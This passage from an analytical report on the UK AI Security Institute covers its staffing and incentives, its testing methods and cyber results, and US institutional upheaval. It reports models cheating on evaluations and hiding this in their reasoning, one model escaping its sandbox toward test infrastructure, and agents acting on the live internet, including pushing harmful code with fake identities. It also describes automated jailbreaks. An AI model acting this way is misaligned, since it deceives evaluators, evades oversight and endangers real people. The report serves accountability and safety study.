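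Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up the science department. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, as part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The same office houses a new AI taskforce that directs all of the government's AI strategy, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The institute is therefore closer to the prime minister than before, and also closer to the people whose job is to get more AI into the economy.

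This kind of support probably helped with everything else. A regulator is more likely to make exceptions to its hiring rules for one of the government's main priorities, and a researcher is more likely to leave a company if the prime minister may read her findings. The support is also insecure, because the institute has no statutory basis and its position depends on who is prime minister.

Reorganisation has drawbacks even when the new arrangement is a promotion. In a House of Lords debate reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko said that such a change takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. The Institute for Government, a think tank, also thought the old science department had made sense. The AI institute was slow to answer Parliament despite being close to the prime minister. In September, the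 Business and Trade Committee complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date it finally got fell in a recess.

### Computers, tools and research

A specialist who takes a large pay cut will want work at least as interesting as the work she left, and much of that depends on equipment. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing in the national AI research network and the supercomputer programme, which it shares with other researchers. That figure is the value of the machines. The institute's budget is separate and less than a twentieth as large.

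They need that power because a serious test involves far more than typing questions. In a demonstration for The New York Times, four staff members asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

The institute also built its own testing software, including Inspect. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a method of scoring the answers. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can run the same tasks on a new model, or give an old model better tools and see how much its score improves. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists companion programs, including one for cyber security tests and ControlArena, which is for experiments on keeping AI systems under control.

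Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect. They hope it will become the industry standard, which would give British firms a supply of people trained on the same software. It should also help the institute replace staff. When a researcher leaves, her tests remain in a form her successor can run, and the successor may already know the software from a university or another testing group. But the successor can't learn from the code which tests have become too easy or what a strange result means.

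The institute's staff can do research that they might otherwise have done at a university or a company. In 2025 they published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people. They also worked with Anthropic on how attackers could corrupt a model through its training data. The institute agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint papers. It also launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme that has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams.

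The freedom has limits. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so some staff cannot build a public reputation from their best work. Its researchers also don't learn how companies train the top models, according to The New York Times, although the institute says on its website that it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold training details. Even so, someone who moves from a company to the institute probably sees less of how the newest models are built than they did before.

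The institute got its specialists through exceptional treatment, and the rest of the government has not had the same success. In March 2026, DSIT still listed a failure to build enough digital skills among its principal risks. A year earlier, 5.2% of civil servants worked in digital and data roles, against a target of 10% by 2030.

### Why would an official become an expert?

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why people in secure government jobs would keep up with a difficult subject, which money and computers do not explain. Some officials in the model care about policy (the zealots) and others do not (the slackers). The legislature decides how much discretion, or freedom to choose the policy, to give them. Zealots will work to become experts and stay in the job in order to use that discretion, which is worthless to slackers.

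A simplified version shows how this works. An official has to choose a policy x. The best choice is θ, which she doesn't know. She knows only its average value, μ, and its variance, σ², which measures how uncertain she is. A wrong choice costs her b(x − θ)², where b is the weight she puts on getting the outcome right. Because the error is squared (economists call this quadratic loss), a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. If she learns nothing, then

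expected loss = b × [(x − μ)² + σ²]

The best she can do is to choose x = μ, which leaves a loss of bσ². If she pays a cost c to find out θ, she can choose exactly the right policy and lose nothing. Learning is therefore worth bσ² to her, and she will do it if

bσ² > c

This holds only if she is free to act on what she learns. If a minister has already fixed the policy, she suffers the same loss whether or not she knows the answer, so she gains nothing by learning it. A slacker, with b = 0, gains nothing either way.

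Suppose a tester has to decide how many weeks of extra safeguard work a new model needs, and the answer is equally likely to be two or eight. Without testing she would choose five, which is wrong by three weeks in either case, so the variance is 3² = 9. If she would give up £10,000 to avoid each unit of squared error, finding out the answer is worth £90,000 to her. If the effort of testing is as bad for her as losing £60,000, she does the work and is £30,000 better off.

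Suppose other people make the decision, and they follow her advice only half the time and otherwise choose five weeks. Finding out is then worth only £45,000 to her, which is less than it costs, so she doesn't do it. With these numbers, it is worthwhile only if they follow her advice more than two-thirds of the time.

A job offer from a company adds another condition. If the outside job pays G more than the government does, and she would have no influence on policy there, she stays only if

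bσ² − c > G

With full discretion she would turn down an extra £25,000 but accept an extra £40,000. Real pay gaps are much bigger. If a company offers £1 million and the institute pays £145,000, G is £855,000. b would then have to be about £102,000, ten times the figure in the example. On these assumptions, only people who care enormously about the outcome would work for the institute.

Outside jobs also change which officials choose to learn. Gailmard and Patty assume that an official's expertise is useful only in her relationship with the government, but knowledge of frontier AI also helps her get another job. If learning costs £60,000 and raises her outside salary by £100,000, even a complete slacker will learn, and then leave. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) studied a related problem with wages and promotion standards, and concluded that the right personnel policies are quite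 different when expertise is valuable in the private sector. They also point out that politicians cannot bind themselves not to meddle, so even a zealot has to guess how long her freedom will last.

The simplified version assumes that the official and the government want the same thing. The full model allows them to disagree, and such disagreement is the main danger in giving zealots discretion. People who accept a large pay cut to work on AI risk probably believe that the risk is serious, and that belief could affect how they read ambiguous evidence. Quadratic loss also treats too much caution and too little as equally bad, but with catastrophic risk, three weeks too few could be far worse than three weeks too many. The simplified version also omits that testers work in teams, enjoy research for its own sake, and have to relearn their subject every few months.

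### The model against the institute's record

The pay fits the model well, since the institute hired people who could earn far more elsewhere. Those who have publicly explained their choice cite the importance of the work. Hogarth also sold his shares, which is stronger evidence of that motive than a public statement.

Discretion fits the facts less well, because the institute can only advise. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers would give it binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later it still had no legal power even to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The lack of that power had just mattered, because the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute and access stopped for 17 days.

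But the staff have considerable informal influence, because they decide what to test and companies often act on their findings. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems and then report back. In the model's terms, the chance that someone acts on the findings is well above zero. Counting informal influence lets the theory fit this case but also makes it harder to disprove, because almost any interesting government job offers some.

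The institute recruited experts even though it hired many of its best-paid specialists on two-year terms with little long-term protection. These contracts test an argument about job security. An early draft of Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2004) argues that, under specific conditions, protecting officials' jobs encourages them to build up expertise. That makes sense where the expertise takes years to learn and is useful only in that job.

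The most likely reason is that they were already experts. The model is about officials who learn on the job, whereas the institute hired people whom companies and universities had already paid to train. Job security matters less to people who can easily find other work. The model becomes more relevant after they arrive, because their knowledge of 2025's AI systems is soon out of date and they have to decide whether keeping up is worth the effort. The institute has continued to test new AI systems, which suggests that most of them do keep up.

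Testing retention would require following each group of recruits past the end of its first contract, and the 15 people on the Commission's list have not reached that point yet. If most of them stay on for less than they could earn elsewhere, the case for the zealots will be much stronger. If they leave when their contracts end, the UK will have found a good way to hire experts temporarily, but it will have to keep recruiting at the same rate.

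The move to the prime minister's office could help or hurt recruitment and retention. Findings that reach the prime minister quickly are more likely to affect decisions, which should make the work more attractive. But ministers in the same building can interfere more easily. Leung stepped back about two months after the move, but she gave personal reasons and kept a part-time role, so her decision is weak evidence about the move's effect.

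### Causes that arrived together

Within a few months in 2023, the UK offered AI researchers money, a mission, freedom to do research and the personal interest of a prime minister. The timing was also unusually good, because ChatGPT had just made the subject urgent and researchers who wanted to work on extreme risks inside a government had almost nowhere else to go. Any of these factors might have mattered most, and the UK's record alone cannot show which.

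The American institute started in the same month as the British one with a similar mission, but it has stayed much smaller and is receiving about $10 million in 2026. Mission and timing were evidently not enough to build a large team, which suggests that money mattered. The comparison is only limited evidence, though, because the British money came with a prime minister's backing, and the American institute had to recruit under different civil service rules and nearer to the AI companies' main offices.

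The effect of the special hiring rules is slightly easier to isolate because they came later. The institute already had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, and it first took its problem to the Commission that year, so it could attract specialists without much help from the new procedure. The rules may have mattered more for the growth from 30 to 100. Testing this would require comparing how long appointments took, and how many candidates dropped out while waiting, before and after the change.

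Two recent decisions may make it easier to separate the causes of the institute's success in recruiting. The Commission has let other organisations use the same fast hiring procedure, and most of them will lack the institute's fame and its link to Downing Street. If they also attract scarce specialists, the hiring rules explain more of that success. The £120 million announced in October 2026 gives the institute more money for much the same mission. If its technical team grows quickly, a lack of money was probably limiting its growth. If it doesn't, the limit may be the number of qualified people willing to work for £145,000.

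## How good have the specialists' judgements been?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been better at measuring what models can do than at predicting what they would do next. Its tests showed a steep rise in models' hacking ability, and another evaluator found a similar rise. But AISI staff did not expect models to beat its hardest test so soon, and misjudged the danger of giving models internet access during tests.

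### From a test to a judgement

The institute's published methods amount to six steps, and each can go wrong.

1. Choose a threat. According to its research agenda, AISI works with security bodies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and government defence scientists, to decide which dangers matter. A danger that none of them has thought of gets no test.
2. Build tasks. These range from written questions to a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. A task that is easy to score may leave out what makes a real attack difficult.
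3. Set a human baseline. People with PhDs answer the same questions, or experts estimate how long a task would take them. If the experts are badly chosen or their estimates are wrong, the comparison misleads.
4. Draw out the model's best performance. Testers give it tools, good instructions and plenty of computing time. If they give up too early, they underestimate it.
5. Test the safeguards. Staff pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. If they find none, a more patient attacker still might.
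6. Infer the real-world risk. Staff combine the results with what they know about attackers and defences. This step involves the most guesswork, because nobody can run a catastrophe as an experiment.

The fourth step can affect the scores considerably. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In mid-2026, AISI found that letting models use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A score therefore depends partly on the testers, and comparing models from different years is fair only if the testers tried equally hard with each.

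### What the institute reported in December 2025

The Trends Report, published in December 2025, brought together two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Staff normally ran each task 10 times per model and averaged the results. They didn't name the models in most of the results, and they kept the details of the riskiest tasks secret, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

| Area | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
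|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone early in a security career | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% better than the experts |
| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | First beat the experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% better than the experts |
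| Simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The biology percentages are relative to the experts' scores. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so 60% better means about 61%. On laboratory advice, the experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%.

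The institute also asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a virus experiment. Their odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, it would imply 54% for the AI group.

This result fits Zhang's later finding that AI greatly helps novices with biology problems on a computer. The institute's claim about practical laboratory work seems less well supported. AISI wrote that models gave "meaningful real-world assistance". In its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gave no success rate for people without a model, and the heavier users may have succeeded more often because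 they were keener. Hong's randomised trial later found no clear benefit from models of the same year. The institute may have stronger unpublished data, but its published evidence doesn't support such a confident conclusion.

Safeguards did improve, but the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours came from only two systems and one type of misuse. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on other recent systems, and the institute defeated the safeguards of every system it tested. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, so more capable models were not reliably better protected.

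The seven hours an expert needed may soon be a poor measure of how hard a jailbreak is to repeat, because attacks can be automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The newest results

In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported that the best models could solve more than half of a set of hacking puzzles for high school students. At the end of 2025, the best models still struggled with many-step attacks on a simulated network.

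That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The first version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. On separate expert-level puzzles, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, gentic.news reported.

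The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

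The test had important limits, most of which the institute listed itself. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models' safeguards were off and that the network had automated protection but no security team. The network was also small, had no cloud services and lacked one of the usual Windows protections. A configuration error gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended. But a bigger budget or a human guide could have made the models more effective.

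The result is strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-protected network when nobody is watching it. It is much weaker evidence that they could beat an alert security team, because the institute's range left out human defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, suggests that this omission matters. It also reports a sharp rise in the model's cyber ability, but the score for evading detection barely improved, at 52% against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

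The institute and Irregular also reached different conclusions. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal, so the rating depends heavily on what counts as well defended. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of ability for its upcoming Astra model. The institute later said its results supported a Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

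The findings on open-weight models, which anyone can download, may matter more to a minister. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A joint test with the US institute found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, also trailed the leading American models. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability will become available between about March and June 2027. Users can cheaply remove such a model's safeguards.

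In October 2026, AISI also published two studies of specialised AI tools for biology. One examined whether coding agents could rebuild such a tool from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original offers less protection. The other found that removing dangerous data before training worked well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

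### Checking the statements against later evidence

The institute rarely makes forecasts that anyone can score, and the Trends Report explicitly isn't one. Some of its statements can still be checked.

| Statement | Later evidence | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in eight months at most | By May 2026 the doubling had sped up | Correct as a limit, too slow as a forecast |
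| December 2025: models struggle with realistic attacks that have many stages | Mythos Preview completed one in April 2026 | Out of date within about four months |
| December 2025: open models are four to eight months behind, according to outside data | Four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in July 2026 | Held up well |
| 2026: Zero Energy would last "a lot longer" | Two models solved it the first time they were tested | Wrong |

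The first line deserves some arithmetic, because a planner could easily have treated the limit as a prediction. If the longest task a model can complete now takes an expert L₀ hours, and that length doubles every d months, then after t months

L = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8 times in a year, compared with eight times if it doubles every four months. A government that planned its cyber defences around the eight-month figure could therefore have been badly unprepared, although the institute had said that progress might be faster.

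The Zero Energy forecast came from the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, who admitted on the day of the announcement that staff had expected the range to last longer. The UK government said one of the institute's founding aims was that Britain should not be "caught off guard" by progress in AI. By that standard the result was a partial success, because the specialists were surprised by their own test rather than by an attacker, and they could tell others. The same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that the risks had changed for every organisation.

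The surprise also left the institute needing another range. When a model succeeds on every run, the range can measure the next model's improvement only by its speed and cost. The last range took five months to build.

### Did testing change any release?

Developers fix some of the weaknesses that outside testers find. OpenAI describes a programme for GPT-6 Astra in which internal and external testers try to jailbreak the model, and the company then makes repairs and checks that old jailbreaks no longer work. In that description, OpenAI doesn't say which problems the UK institute found. The institute describes finding and fixing vulnerabilities with developers as a key part of its work, but the public can't see everything it found or how much each repair helped.

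No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a model because of the institute's results. The institute may still have influence, since a company that fixes a problem before the planned release date has no delay to announce.

The institute can have little time to judge a model before its release. It tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI, which had already rated the model's cyber ability as Critical, launched it within about a week. The institute's results were not public until 1 December. The institute was quicker with Mythos Preview, publishing its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government body outside the US with access to that model for safety testing.

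### When the models cheat

A test score means little if the model got the answer by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models did this in the institute's cyber tests. Staff counted a model as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the limits of its task to reach the goal. They used another AI system to read each model's reasoning and actions, and checked that system against examples they had identified by hand.

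All five models tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Share of runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models tried to cheat in an average of 11% of runs, or about one in nine. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor could miss attempts. Asking the models was little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so the institute suspects that how a company trains its model matters a great deal.

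Cheating also significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, addresses the issue for the US institute.

AISI staff checked whether cheating by models had inflated the institute's earlier results. They read the records of published capability tests by hand and believe that no model cheated successfully in them. The check was sensible, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that staff know how to spot, and AISI expects detection to get harder. Still, the study counts in favour of the institute's competence, because its staff looked for a flaw in their own measurements and published what they found.

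The study also contained a warning. In one test, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model went outside the institute's systems and tried to get into the testing infrastructure from there. The attempt failed, and the institute strengthened its security. The institute published this account on 21 July, and four days later other agents began to act against people outside the institute.

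### The agents that acted against real people

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a real person to approve it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

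Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures can't show how often either model would do such things elsewhere. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent, and the institute had switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The team caught it through general security monitoring, because the tests themselves were not being monitored as they ran.

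Several of the causes were the institute's own choices. It had given the agents open internet access without telling them what they must not do there. Some tasks again had setup errors that made them look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

Here the institute failed at the kind of judgement it exists to make. It was supposed to leave decisions about acceptable risk to others, but its staff accepted a risk on behalf of strangers who knew nothing about it when they connected these agents to the internet. A generalist ethics body might well have asked who could be hurt and whether they had agreed, even if it had not foreseen what the agents would do.

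Cyber Daily reported that the institute made the incident public on 4 August. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incident was a stunt to show off the power of the companies' products. That seems unlikely, because the institute itself announced it and put much of the blame on its own decisions.

It paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced three changes:

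- Tighter controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify instead of allowing by default.
- Monitoring that watches a test while it runs and can flag or block actions outside its limits.
- A review of how staff design tests, including checks that a task is solvable and plans to contain an agent that breaks the rules.

The institute then resumed most of its testing after a pause of about two months. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House's request to withhold new models covered several that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September, during the pause.

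The incident led to some useful research. By the end of September the institute had built a simulation of the same kind of behaviour, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October the institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were in a test. If the models could tell, good behaviour in a simulation is poor evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

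### What the tests cannot show about catastrophe

Success at a task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better-equipped tester. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes test results as a lower bound on capability. It also warns that it is unclear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

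A few runs can establish that a model is good at something. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. Ruling out rare behaviour takes far more data. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction q of its runs, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

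n ≈ 3/q

To be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a single case.

In one example from the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 test records for models deliberately underperforming without being told to, and found none. At best, this shows that the rate was below about 0.11%, or one in 900. At that rate, a company running a million similar tasks a day could still have 1,100 cases among them. This limit assumes that the search would have caught every case, and AISI warned that its monitor might miss some.

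As with the novice and the pathogen, testing covers only part of the estimate. It provides little evidence about how many people want to cause mass harm with a cyberattack, or whether the damage would spread faster than others could repair it. If an estimate multiplies three probabilities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the result is uncertain by a factor of up to 1,000. A more precise test score would reduce only part of that uncertainty.

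The institute measures what AI systems can do, but its published reports don't estimate the probability of catastrophe. Such an estimate would be hard to check, since there have been no AI catastrophes to compare it with. The AI Barometer's panels did rank how likely various harms were, but they didn't test any systems.

The institute could still show how good its judgement is by publishing forecasts of smaller events. Suppose its staff had said in November that Zero Energy had an 80% chance of surviving its first test. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero Energy did not survive, so the forecast would have scored 0.8² = 0.64. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. One bad score proves little, but after a few dozen such forecasts ministers would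 know how much to trust the next one.

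## How far do specialist institutes depend on governments and AI companies?

Since April 2026 the American institute has lost two directors and stopped publishing its research, and the British one temporarily lost access to new American models. Nobody involved gave poor testing as the reason. Even an institute that does good work can lose its staff or its access to models, because a government employs the staff and private companies own the models.

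### Three names and no permanent director

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | The Trump administration renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's job within days, and Chris Fall replaces him |
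| May 2026 | The Commerce Department takes details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website |
| June 2026 | The White House tells the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns, and the head of NIST becomes acting director |
| October 2026 | The centre has its third name, and the White House plans to take in three of its senior officials |

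The first renaming removed the word "safety", while the second seems to have been mostly a change in terminology. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) mentions an order directing the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The changes of director did more damage. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was chosen in April 2026, but accounts of what happened next differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department picked Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked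 Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a legal dispute.

The Washington Post's account is more convincing than the Commerce Department's. The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, so its account doesn't explain why it changed its mind so quickly.

Fall held the post for three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It still had not named one by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

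The centre has kept at least some of its experts. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The Associated Press reported departures but did not say how many.

The Associated Press put the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American figure because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the American total for 2026 to $15 million. Both comparisons are about right, but the loan makes American funding look higher in 2026 than in later years.

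### A tester that nobody has to listen to

The centre's tests were available in June 2026, when the government made its biggest decision yet about a frontier model, but they seem to have had little effect on that decision.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing. It asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days before general release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as its Mythos models. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to the models over a suspected security flaw. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it was unsure how else to comply (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*).

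The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed for Anthropic's models to return.

Transformer also compared the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released alongside their models. The documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. This suggests that the American centre found nothing, but doesn't prove it, because the centre may have passed on results that the companies did not publish.

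Outsiders have little else to judge by, because the June instruction stopped the centre's reports. The White House cited national security, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Testing continued, but the results went to officials instead of the public. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help someone repeat it. The British institute publishes its scores but leaves out the dangerous details.

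The new system is more closed than that. Under the June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber security agency run a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, summarised these arrangements in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre publish what it could, because other researchers build on its work. In August five Democratic senators also criticised the system, calling the standards for judging a model's security risk opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

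The halt also conflicted with the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing this work. Yet in July NIST's website carried the centre and the UK institute's joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The halt therefore had exceptions, and the public doesn't know how officials choose them.

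The secrecy makes it much harder to assess the centre's competence. The British institute was wrong about how long its hardest cyber range would last, and people know this because it published the result. If the American centre made a similar mistake in the autumn of 2026, only a few officials would know.

### Closer to the White House

By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

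The hopeful reading has some merit. The centre had little influence over the June decisions from inside NIST, several steps away from the people who made them. A White House official told The Information that the reason for moving the three senior officials was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Being close to power also doesn't by itself stop an institute from publishing. Britain also moved its institute into the prime minister's department, in July 2026, and the institute has since published embarrassing findings about its own tests and alarming ones about OpenAI's models.

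But a Commerce official cited by Reuters said the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around April. If so, Burns's removal, the loss of public reports and Fall's departure all happened while the White House was involved. That involvement had brought no visible increase in the budget by November.

On that record, the centre has already lost some independence, and the hoped-for benefits have not yet appeared. The optimists would have good evidence if the centre got a permanent director who was free to publish, or if the White House changed a decision because of the centre's tests. Under the present rules, though, the public might never hear about such a change.

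### A bill to make it permanent

On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the bill with support from both parties. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

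Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for the centre's work. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule on new spending had set the $20 million ceiling. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, saying that nobody yet knew the right number.

After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and have to be introduced again.

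Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also drafted a larger bill that would authorise $100 million. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reports that most Democrats objected to this, leaving the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

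A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a secure job. It would not guarantee funding, because authorising $20 million only permits Congress to provide the money, which it decides separately each year. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding and the biosecurity board lost most of its members, although both bodies still exist in law. To prevent what happened in 2026, a law would need to protect the director from dismissal without cause and give the centre a right to publish, but the bill's reported terms included neither protection.

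### Seventeen days in September and October

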